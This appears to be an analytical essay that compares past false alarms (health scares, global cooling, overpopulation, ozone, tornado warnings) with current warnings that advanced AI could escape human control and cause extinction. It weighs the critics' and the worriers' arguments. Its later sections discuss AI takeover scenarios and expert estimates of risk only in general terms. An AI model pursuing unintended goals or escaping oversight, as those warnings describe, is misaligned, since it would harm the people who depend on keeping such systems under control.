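Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closest to a fair sample in his 2004 book on health scares. He used 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, taken from a book Edward Lawless published in 1977. Lawless chose his cases before scientists had settled many of them, so he could not have picked those by how they turned out. RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*, a notice for a talk by Mazur, lists thalidomide, asbestos, DDT, oral contraceptives and the flavouring MSG among the 31.

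Mazur judged 18 of the 31 warnings (58 per cent) valid and 13 mistaken, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in *Resources*, the magazine of the institute that published the book. Even if the 31 cases were a random sample of such controversies, there are so few of them that the real share of valid warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 75 per cent.

He also looked for signs that a reader could have spotted at the start. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when a government official or a campaign group raised them. They were also more often true when they appeared alone than when they appeared among many other health scares. Neither the amount of news coverage nor hype made a difference. If that holds for other kinds of warning, the excited magazine articles about cooling weren't evidence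 for or against it.

Mazur found these patterns in the cases he already had, so they need testing on other cases. Rachel Carson's attack on DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962) fits neither pattern. Carson wrote as a journalist and citizen, and her readers had recently lived through a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency wanted to know how often governments had regulated something harmless. In 2001 it published a set of case studies in which officials had ignored early warnings that proved right. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, and received none that they thought suitable. Twelve years later, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reported a much longer search. (This is Steffen Foss Hansen, not the NASA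 climatologist.)

They searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This gave them 88 cases that somebody had called needless. To count a case as a false positive, they required that regulators had acted on the suspected risk and that scientists were now at least 67 per cent confident it did not exist. Adding up the verdicts in their list gives these totals:

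| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulation followed | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy had risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu vaccination, 1976 |

The figure of four false positives out of 88 depends heavily on the definition. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in any ordinary sense, and it did harm, because British parents stopped having their children vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner leave it out of the four because no government restricted the vaccine. The same row of their table also includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women, so we can't judge whether an alarm was false by whether governments regulated. If we count all 11 cases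 in that row as false anyway, there are 15 false alarms and 28 real risks, and 65 per cent of these warnings were true. With only the four official false positives, the figure is 88 per cent.

The 32 undecided cases could greatly raise or lower the share of warnings that proved false. At least one now looks more likely to be false. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, even among people who had used them for ten years or more.

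Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, thought the rules for classing a risk as "real" were too loose. His *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) responded to the first version of the count, in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox objected that the rules treated doubtful statistical associations as proven causes and regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements, and so could label even a non-existent risk as real. MSG may be an example, since it is among the 28 risks classed as real though most food regulators consider it safe.

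The list names Mazur, alone or among others, as alleging a false alarm in seven cases. Hansen and Tickner accepted none of these as a false positive, and they judged two, MSG and mercury in fish, to be real risks. If Mazur had counted both warnings as mistaken and Hansen and Tickner are right, his count of true warnings rises from 18 to 20 out of 31, a fairly small change given how sharply they disagree about method.

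The larger problem is that Hansen and Tickner drew their 88 cases from accusations, mostly in a few books by critics of regulation, so they left out every warning that nobody had accused of being false. Their count is better evidence about the critics than about warnings in general. They judged the critics plainly wrong in 28 cases, including the ozone layer and global warming. Global cooling isn't on the list, and it wouldn't have met their definition anyway, since the American government seems to have done little about it except pay for research.

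One of the four accepted cases dates from the same years as the cooling scare and had much worse results. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus that resembled the one of 1918, and one of them died. Every new strain that experts knew of had caused a major epidemic, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme in December, fearing that it was causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. Doctors had by then reported 107 cases, six of them fatal, and the illness was several times as common among vaccinated people as among the unvaccinated.

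One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Others thought it would take too long to distribute once people started falling ill. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people a real epidemic might have killed.

### Dated forecasts of climate catastrophe

A third count, by Rode and Fischbeck (2021) in *Apocalypse now?*, covers forecasts of catastrophe from climate change, which had the worst record of the three. Their university, Carnegie Mellon, announced that they had found 79 such forecasts going back to 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and none of the 48 had come true.

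That record is terrible, partly because of what Rode and Fischbeck counted. They point out that apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure", though most climate disasters, unlike extinction, would leave people to record them. The 48 failures are good evidence that people who put a date on climate catastrophe are unreliable, but much weaker evidence about scientists who forecast a rise in temperature, because Rode and Fischbeck did not collect forecasts of that sort.

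They also found that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other forecasters, and that forecasts mentioning it had a smaller presence online. So the warnings most people see are disproportionately those that mention no uncertainty. They suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. They add that scientists who try to present a united front may make the danger seem more serious but themselves less believable.

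Bjorn Lomborg, a Danish writer who accepts that climate change is a real problem but thinks people exaggerate it, has made the most prominent use of this count. In a *Jordan Times* column of 26 October, Lomborg (2025) wrote that a recent study "counts almost a hundred environmental doomsday predictions" by environmentalists. He said that two-thirds of them had predicted doom by dates that had already passed, and that all of these had proved false. The column first appeared in the New York Post in September as *Fearmongering predictions about climate change keep falling apart* (2025). It does not name the study, but a later printing, *Apocalypse Not* (Lomborg, 2026), links to Rode and Fischbeck.

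He gets the main result right, though "almost a hundred" is a generous rounding of 79 predictions. The dates of 61 per cent had passed by the end of 2020, and more passed between then and 2025, so his figure of two-thirds may well be correct. His statement that environmentalists made the predictions is imprecise, since Rode and Fischbeck compared scientists with non-scientists.

His examples are a bigger problem. The column and the study are both about climate alarm, but most of the failures he describes are about food, oil and metals. He also cites Maurice Strong, who chaired the 1972 United Nations environment summit and said the world had ten years to avoid environmental catastrophe. Strong was setting a deadline for action, and the catastrophe might follow years after a missed deadline. The fact that nothing had collapsed by 1982 therefore doesn't settle whether he was right, though it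 doesn't help his credibility.

Lomborg has better evidence than the count of false warnings. He writes that floods, droughts, storms and wildfires killed about half a million people a year in the 1920s and fewer than 9,000 a year over the past decade. These figures bear on how dangerous the weather is now, regardless of who was wrong about it before. But deaths fell partly because forecasters now warn people of storms and floods in time for them to get out of the way, so the decline is a poor reason to ignore warnings.

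### Four warnings from the same years

Counts like these leave out most of the detail. The table compares the cooling scare with three other warnings people heard in the 1970s.

| Warning | Forecast | Evidence in the 1970s | What governments did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | More cooling and poor harvests; in a few versions, an ice age | A measured fall in northern temperatures, of disputed cause | Research | Northern temperatures stopped falling within a few years |
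| Overpopulation | Hundreds of millions of deaths from hunger | Measured population growth, and a guess that farming could not keep up | Birth control, some of it forced | Famines killed millions, not hundreds of millions |
| Ozone loss | A loss of several per cent over many decades | Laboratory chemistry, with no loss yet measured | Bans on spray-can gases, then a treaty | A severe loss over Antarctica, then slow recovery |
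| Greenhouse warming | 1.5 to 4.5°C for doubled carbon dioxide | Measured carbon dioxide, physics and models, with no clear warming yet | Research, then treaties; emissions kept rising | About 1°C of warming since the 1970s |

The famine warning came from Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University. His 1968 book *The Population Bomb* opened with "the battle to feed all of humanity is over." Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), a hostile article in a newsletter about failed alarms, also quotes him as saying "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come". The world had 3.5 billion people when he wrote the book and has more than eight billion now. Farming became about three times as productive while the population doubled.

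Plant breeders and farmers did a great deal to prevent famine, which Ehrlich might cite in his defense, but they were not acting on his warning. New wheat varieties were already growing in India when his book came out, and India's 1968 wheat harvest beat the previous record by about a third. He had the population figures right but paid too little attention to changes in farming. As Pessimists Archive tells it, he still believed at 90 that his only mistake was to give the wrong dates, but the date was central to a forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s.

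People did far more harm in the name of overpopulation than in the name of cooling. Warnings of cooling led to a new climate research centre. In the name of overpopulation, Indian officials forcibly sterilised large numbers of people in the mid-1970s, and China limited most couples in its cities to one child from about 1980. India had run a national family planning programme since 1952, and China's leaders relied on projections by their own scientists, so Pessimists Archive overstates Ehrlich's influence when it blames both policies on governments adopting his ideas. But he was one of the best-known voices in a wider panic that made coercion seem reasonable.

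Ehrlich's forecast and the magazines' forecasts of hunger from cooling failed partly for the same reason. Both assumed that farmers could not grow much more food, and the rough doubling of world cereal harvests since 1975 would have proved both wrong. A critic who lists them as two separate false alarms is partly counting one mistake twice.

The ozone warning began in 1974 with Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine. They worked out that the chlorofluorocarbons in spray cans and refrigerators were too stable to break down in the lower air. The gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because the reactions regenerate it. Other chemists could check each step, but nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. The United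 States banned most uses of the gases in spray cans in 1978.

For several years, it seemed possible that concern about ozone loss had been an overreaction. The National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 7 per cent in 1976 and about 16 per cent in 1979, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. At that point, ozone could reasonably have been called a false alarm. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third in spring, which nobody had forecast. Chlorine was reacting on the surfaces of icy clouds, a process the models had left out.

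Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut production of the gases, and later agreed to end it almost completely. The ozone layer is now recovering, and scientists expect it to return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world and in the 2060s over Antarctica. In 2009 NASA researchers simulated a world without the controls and found that about two-thirds of the ozone would have disappeared by 2065. This is the clearest averted harm of the four. The original forecasters identified the cause correctly but misjudged the size and location of the damage, and in the early 1980s their warning looked weaker than it was.

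Greenhouse warming differs from ozone loss mainly in what people did about it. Forecasters in the 1970s had similar kinds of evidence for both, but controls on greenhouse emissions came late and were weak, so the world has seen the result. The Charney panel's range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide still contains most modern estimates.

Mazur's signs only partly separate the two true warnings from the two false ones. The rule about sources works for Ehrlich, who studied butterflies and made his case in a popular book, and for Molina and Rowland, who published in *Nature*. But Rasool and Schneider's paper on aerosols was also ordinary research from a respected institution, and it was wrong about how carbon dioxide and haze would balance. The rule about isolation fails altogether, because all four warnings were made in a decade already full of environmental alarms, and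 two of them were true.

These four cases were chosen because they are famous, so they can't show how often warnings prove false. They do suggest that whether a forecast rests on a testable cause is a better guide than how alarming it sounds. Forecasters could test the chemistry of ozone and the physics of carbon dioxide piece by piece, whereas Ehrlich and those who expected the cooling to continue were mostly extending a recent trend. Aerosols are an exception, because they do cool the Earth, so the expectation of cooling had some physical basis.

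### Whether people stop listening

Even a false alarm that does no harm at the time could do harm later if it leads people to ignore the next warning. The publisher's description of Mazur's book lists lost credibility for regulators and a weaker response to the next set of risks among the harms of acting on a false warning.

Tornado warnings are a good way to test whether false alarms make people take later warnings less seriously. About three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the stated area and period. The National Weather Service issues them all, but some counties get many more false alarms than others. If false alarms do have this effect, people in those counties should be slower to take shelter.

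Tornado casualties suggest that people stop responding to warnings after many false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, allowing for differences such as the strength of the storm and the length of the warning. They measured each area's false alarm ratio, the share of its warnings that no tornado followed. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. They did not observe what people did on hearing a warning, so they had to infer that people had stopped responding.

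Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), surveyed 804 residents of counties that had received tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, within a month of each event. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, which supports the economists. But a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict how frequent its residents thought false alarms were, and it is hard to see how false alarms could make people complacent without their noticing. Perhaps people pick up habits from their neighbours without keeping count, or perhaps the counties differ in some other way that the survey did not measure.

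The largest of these surveys found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), ran four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and matched the answers to official records for each county. The actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people had taken protective action. Like Trainor's group, they found no link between the actual ratio and the one people perceived. But people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take protective action, as were people who thought the alerts were accurate. Maybe those who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more care.

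The null result of Lim and colleagues is less decisive than their sample size suggests. The average false alarm ratio in their respondents' counties was about 88 per cent, and for nearly a third of them it was 100 per cent, so there were few places with reliable warnings for comparison. A county's ratio can also be 100 per cent because it had only a couple of warnings in five years, and such random variation hides real effects.

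Other studies they cite also disagree. In 2015, Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service, and that people with less trust reported weaker intentions to respond to future warnings. In 2017, Sabrina Jauernic and Matthew Van den Broeke found that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter, the opposite of what Lim's group found. In 2016, Michael Lindell and colleagues found a negative relationship too weak to distinguish from chance.

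An experiment avoids some of these difficulties because the researcher decides who gets the false alarms. In 2015 Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had volunteers play officials who decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. A computer advised the volunteers, giving some groups more false alarms than others. Volunteers made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low, and reducing the rate slightly did not significantly change how often they followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing helped more, leading them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

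A cry-wolf effect probably exists, but it seems modest and hard to detect within the range of false alarms people normally encounter. Tornado warnings also differ greatly from climate warnings. Alabama residents hear the same agency issue the same kind of tornado warning several times a year, and learn within the hour whether it was right. Someone who doubts global warming because of a 1975 magazine article may not have been born when it appeared, and is usually relying on somebody else's account of it. The way people retell a false alarm could then matter more than the number of false alarms.

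Forecasters can reduce false alarms by warning less often, and American tornado forecasters have tried this. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they became no more skilful but set a higher threshold for issuing a warning. They raised fewer false alarms, but they also missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons thinks the change has merit. But his study with Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice led to about the same number of casualties, so trading one for the other gains little. Forecasters who publish the probability, as LeClerc and Joslyn did, can still mention a danger they think unlikely.

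## The argument applied to warnings about AI

Researchers who warn about AI fear that companies will build systems more capable than people, and that these systems will pursue unintended goals and escape human control. They often put a probability on the danger. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone. Hours later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (research on making AI do what people intend), confirmed this and put the chance at more than one in ten within ten years. More than 20 members of Congress called for action, according to Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an essay by Ian Duncan.

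Three days after Coxon resigned, the American opinion site Issues & Insights replied with the argument from past false alarms. *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) begins with his warning, followed by one from Greta Thunberg about fossil fuels and one from Paul Ehrlich about famine. The site's editors wrote that they would be concerned if they hadn't already heard "countless predictions" of this kind.

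### Few critics mention cooling

Hardly anyone seems to have published an argument that goes directly from global cooling to AI. The best evidence that people make it comes from an opponent, Scott Alexander, who complained about it in 2024 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that people kept citing past fears that never came true, usually "overpopulation, global cooling, etc.", and concluding that he needn't worry about AI. He was mostly describing conversations, so we can't check how often cooling came up.

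Critics who publish the argument prefer cases other than global cooling. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of CSIS, a Washington research institute, described AI as the latest in a series of panics, including those over famine, overpopulation and peak oil, that had all "proven to be wrong". Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, recalled four failed prophecies and advised *Reason* readers to be skeptical of fears of AI. Miron's *Will AI Destroy the World?* listed six failed predictions about technology. *The Irish Times* has printed the argument at least twice, in *AI is the latest obsession of the doomsday merchants* (2023) and *AI apocalypse?* (2026).

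Many confident forecasts of disaster did fail. Bailey cites S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution, who predicted in 1970 that three-quarters of animal species would be extinct before 2000. But several of the critics' other examples are poor.

| Failed prediction | Cited in | What the critic leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The next pandemic would kill tens of millions (2019) | CSIS | The World Health Organization put the extra deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone at nearly 15 million |
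| The world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s (1977) | Issues & Insights | President Carter said this could happen if demand kept growing by 5 per cent a year |
| The odds were three to one against humanity surviving the century (1963) | Bailey | Bertrand Russell was giving odds, and governments later signed treaties to reduce the danger |
| A depleted ozone layer would bring "worldwide incineration" | The Irish Times | The real warning was about ultraviolet light, and governments stopped production of the gases |
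| Nobody would want a computer at home (1977) | Miron | The forecaster expected too little of a technology |

Four of Miron's six examples are of people dismissing a new technology, including an astronomer who thought online shopping would never work and a Microsoft chief who thought the iPhone would fail. These are reasons to distrust people who say that a new technology won't matter much, as many sceptics say about AI.

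Two other critics treat global warming as the earlier false alarm. The Spectator Australia's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026) mentions Al Gore's prediction that the Arctic's summer ice would be gone by 2014. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* gives a longer list of missed dates. Some activists and politicians did set dates that passed without the disasters they predicted. But the warming that scientists forecast in the 1970s arrived, so global warming is a poor example of a false alarm.

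### From "possible" to "soon"

Ben Landau-Taylor makes the best case for the sceptics in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), because he tries to explain how the mistake happens. In his account, researchers describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then describe it happening within a decade or two, which requires much shakier assumptions. Activists and journalists repeat the story without the assumptions. After twenty or thirty years people get bored, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

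In his view, the error is to go from saying that a disaster is possible to saying that it is near. The global cooling scare fits his account well, though he doesn't mention it. Another ice age is possible, and Kukla and Matthews told President Nixon that the change might be due very soon, though they admitted they couldn't say when.

Landau-Taylor finds similar weaknesses in forecasts about AI. In a long 2020 analysis of when AI might transform the world, Ajeya Cotra assumed what she called a "relatively unrealistic path" because it was simpler to analyse. In 2025 a group of forecasters published the scenario *AI 2027*. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match people at most mental work, but their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. They first explained this in a footnote, then moved the explanation to the top after readers took the title as a firm prediction.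 The 1973 *Science Digest* article had a similar mismatch between its title and its text.

Landau-Taylor goes too far when he says that every such warning makes this leap. By the 1960s two governments had nuclear weapons ready to launch, so nobody had to guess when that danger would arrive. He also says the technology of 2026 doesn't seem close to destroying civilisation, but offers no measurement to support this. He rightly tells readers to judge each warning on its technical merits, so the record of failures can't settle the question by itself.

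### Dates nobody will give

The newsletter Pessimists Archive reasonably asks Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, by what date he will admit he was wrong if nothing terrible has happened. Yudkowsky avoids giving dates on principle, but he once said that a child conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Those children will reach kindergarten in about 2028, but "a fair chance" is so vague that he could call the remark correct whether or not they survive.

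An article in The Dossier calls AI alarm "unfalsifiable" on the grounds that alarmists take job losses as proof of the danger, and if there are none, they say the warning came just in time or the harm is still on its way. But the same article tries to refute a forecast by Senator Bernie Sanders's committee that AI could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, citing Yale researchers who found the labour market mostly stable. Data could refute that forecast, so it is falsifiable, though the Yale figures don't refute it yet because it was only months old.

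The political scientist John Mueller makes a sharper version of this complaint in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau declared that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war, and he lost credibility as the years passed without one. Mueller thinks AI alarmists are more careful, because if they give humanity a 10 per cent chance of dying out within ten years and everyone survives, they can say they were "90 percent right".

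He is right that survival would be only weak evidence against such forecasts, but the people who make them also make shorter-term forecasts that we can check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, who have excellent records on ordinary questions, how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists said 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists were also more worried about extinction, so this result slightly favours the worried side. Across all the questions the institute could check by 2025, however, it found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy and how much they feared extinction.

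### What alarm can cost

Lewis expects unnecessary rules to hold back the economy and to hurt poor people more than elites. The Pessimists Archive article argues that a pause in AI research would kill people who might have been saved by new drugs. It responded to an open letter of March 2023 in which Elon Musk and hundreds of others asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Nobody has shown how many people would die because of such a pause, but slower medical research does real harm.

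Alarm may also do harm even if it leads to no new law. The Dossier suggests that some employers may have stopped hiring junior staff because they expect AI to do the work, not because it already does. Newell Street's *On AI Doom*, a blog post about the risk of an AI takeover, describes a man who threw a petrol bomb at the gate of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while carrying papers about humanity's near-certain extinction. People who say extinction is nearly certain should expect some listeners to act on the warning, though one man's violence can't show that it is false.

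These costs matter when deciding how to respond to the danger, but they don't make it less likely. Safety research is cheap and would be useful even if the worst fears are wrong. Far stronger evidence would be needed to justify Yudkowsky's proposal that governments shut down advanced AI development and bomb data centres that break the ban. Similarly, in the 1970s a climate research centre was easy to justify, but covering the Arctic with soot was not.

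Bailey prefers to let companies learn by trial and error, because people are bad at predicting disasters. Trial and error works well when the errors are small enough to fix. The people he is answering think the first serious mistake with a superhuman system could be the last, so he needs to show that they are wrong. If people are bad at predicting disasters, his own expectation that companies will notice trouble in time is also doubtful.

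### One example is not a count

Alexander replies that some fears came true. People worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, which killed or poisoned many people. He says that a critic who uses past panics as a reason for calm would have to show that people worry needlessly more often than they worry too little. He thinks nobody has shown this, and that it may be impossible to show.

Alexander also admits that his own side makes the same mistake. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might do it. Alexander had enjoyed this story as a warning against calling superhuman AI impossible. But we can learn as little about AI from one wrong dismissal as from one needless fear. At most, each story can refute a claim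 of complete certainty.

Alexander's reply works against anyone who offers a single example, but he overstates it when he says that a case of needless worry "proves literally nothing". That is true only if the old and new warnings share no sources or methods. Researchers have also tried the count he thinks nearly impossible, and Mazur's 31 health warnings split fairly evenly between true warnings and false alarms. That sample is small and doesn't cover threats to all of humanity, so it doesn't help the critics much. Landau-Taylor's argument is harder for Alexander to dismiss, because it identifies a particular error that AI researchers might be repeating.

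### Ten doses of an untested drug

Another common complaint is that people have raised the alarm about each new AI system and nothing terrible has happened. Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, said in December 2024 that people were starting to discount the warnings because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

Alexander answered this complaint in an essay read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). A patient wants to try an experimental drug, and his doctor says that 100 milligrams might not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 and then 500 milligrams, and the patient is fine each time. By now the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander concludes that a warning that a disaster might happen now doesn't count as a failed prediction if the disaster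 doesn't happen.

In his story, a fatal dose certainly exists, but people disagree about whether AI has an equivalent. An example with invented numbers can allow for that doubt. Suppose there are ten doses, each larger than the last, and an even chance that all of them are safe. If they aren't all safe, each is equally likely to be the fatal one.

| Doses taken safely | Chance that any later dose kills | Chance that the next dose kills |
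|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Each safe dose makes the drug less frightening overall, as the patient says, but the doctor is right to be at least as careful about the next dose as about the first. If one of the doses is fatal, there are now fewer left that it could be. This reasoning assumes that a fatal dose is equally likely to come at any point in the course. If dangerous drugs usually kill at one of the first few doses, several safe ones should make the patient less worried about the next one too.

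The example applies only to people who said that something "might" happen. A doctor who said that 100 milligrams would probably kill the patient made a bad prediction and deserves less trust. There seem to be few failed predictions of that sort about AI. The pause letter gave no date for a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to today's AI, said in 2023 that systems smarter than people might be 5 to 20 years away, and that period hasn't ended.

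Some people who want regulation have made mistakes that look like false alarms. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit group, proposed strict controls on a class of AI models, some of them smaller than models already in public use. The group didn't predict that those models would cause a disaster, but people who remember the proposal may reasonably discount its next one.

### Trains, electricity and the bomb

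At the same event as Roose, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once expected all sorts of inventions, including trains and electricity, to end the world. Victorian doctors worried that the shaking and speed of trains could drive passengers mad. New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires in 1889, after a crowd watched a lineman die in them. These were fears of injury and death, some of them sensible, and it's hard to find anyone serious who thought trains or electricity would end the world.

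The Newell Street blogger looked for earlier cases in which experts had feared for humanity's survival, and found only nuclear weapons. In 1974, geneticists paused some experiments on combining DNA, but they weren't afraid of extinction, and they resumed a year later under safety rules. Members of the public feared that a particle accelerator near Geneva would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists were not seriously concerned. Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky founded, made a similar point in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca. He agreed that many people who warned about new technologies had been wrong, but said that those who warned about nuclear weapons had been right.

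The blogger's list should also include a warning about bombing. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that bombing would wipe out European civilisation in the next war, and Landau-Taylor shows that many educated people of the time agreed. European civilisation survived. By Landau-Taylor's figures, the Second World War killed about 7 per cent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. Baldwin's warning is a better precedent for sceptics than trains because he was right that the bombers would come but wrong about what they would do to civilisation.

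The example of nuclear weapons doesn't settle the matter either. The danger was real, but the catastrophe hasn't happened, partly because governments worked hard to prevent it. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, an essay about similar fears in the 1920s, sensibly treats the resemblance to today's fears as a reason to separate habitual alarm from real dangers, not as proof that they are all baseless.

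### Bill McKibben's opposite lesson

Bill McKibben, who wrote one of the first popular books on global warming in 1989, draws the opposite lesson from climate change. In Scientific American's *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology*, an interviewer asked him about criticism that he was too alarmist about AI. He said he was used to it because people had said the same about his climate warnings, and he wished those critics had been right. In 2023 he signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by PBS, that people had failed to heed the early climate warnings and that it would be smart to think carefully about AI.

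The Dossier's writer takes the same remark as evidence that McKibben is a serial alarmist who has added to his "catalog of apocalypses". The writer is wrong to treat McKibben's climate warning as a failure. But McKibben's argument has the same weakness as the argument from global cooling, because he chose a single warning for how it turned out. He was also right about the climate largely because he relied on physics that climate scientists had worked out, and that physics has no bearing on AI. His reasons for worrying about AI are partly different too. He told the interviewer that even if AI works as intended, it will replace human beings as "the measure of meaning in the world". That might be a good reason to oppose AI, but it isn't a forecast of extinction.

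His comparison works better as an argument about delay. If people wait until a danger is obvious, it may be much harder to deal with, as happened with carbon dioxide. That is a reason to study plausible dangers early, but it doesn't help us judge which dangers are plausible.

### Five tests

Pessimists Archive, quoted in The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*, advises people judging a new technology to ask how it resembles earlier ones as well as how it differs. Both questions are also useful for judging warnings.

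| | Cooling in the 1970s | AI in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is warning | A few climatologists and several popular writers | Leading researchers, heads and staff of AI companies, campaigners |
| How far experts agree | Few papers pointed to cooling | Many see some risk, but estimates run from under 1 per cent to 50 per cent or more |
| What people have measured | A fall in northern temperatures | Growing abilities, and some worrying behaviour in tests |
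| Time scale | From decades to thousands of years | Mostly years to decades |
| Conditions | Much more haze, or no human influence on the climate | Somebody builds AI more capable than people and can't control it |

The clearest difference from the cooling scare is who is giving the warning. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI, signed the same 2023 statement as McKibben, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also lists nuclear scientists, pandemic scientists and philosophers among those who signed. Predictions of cooling never had support like this. Bryson was a respected climatologist, but the best-known modellers of the atmosphere were working on warming, and coal companies weren't telling the public that their smoke might cause an ice age.

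Several critics think AI companies' involvement makes the warnings less believable. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) says that the industry insiders' predictions have mostly been wrong, and that working in the industry makes these people less reliable. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), he argues that the industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. In *AI alarmism is all too human*, Pitcher (2026) suspects that scare stories keep investors interested. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) points to reports that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most.

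These are reasons to be careful, but a profit motive explains only some of the warnings. According to Huxiu, Coxon gave up his shares two months before they fully vested. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Bengio works at a university. People with a financial interest can also be sincere. Thomas Edison publicised the dangers of alternating current while he was selling a rival system, and he seems to have believed what he said.

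Duncan raises a more serious worry in the essay that Huxiu translated. He writes that AI risk assessors and the people they assess belong to one circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances, with no proper rules on conflicts of interest. If so, a long list of names may represent only a few independent judgements. He wants declarations of interests to be compulsory and outsiders to repeat the tests. Those measures would be better than ignoring the people who know the systems best.

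The comparison favours the sceptics more on expert agreement. The largest survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, received answers from 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, about 15 per cent of those invited. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, was 5 per cent. The median was 10 per cent for a question specifically about this happening because people lost control of AI. Losing control is only one way it could happen, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Different researchers answered the two questions, but the result suggests that many were guessing. This inconsistency supports Landau-Taylor's doubt that collecting such answers tells us anything.

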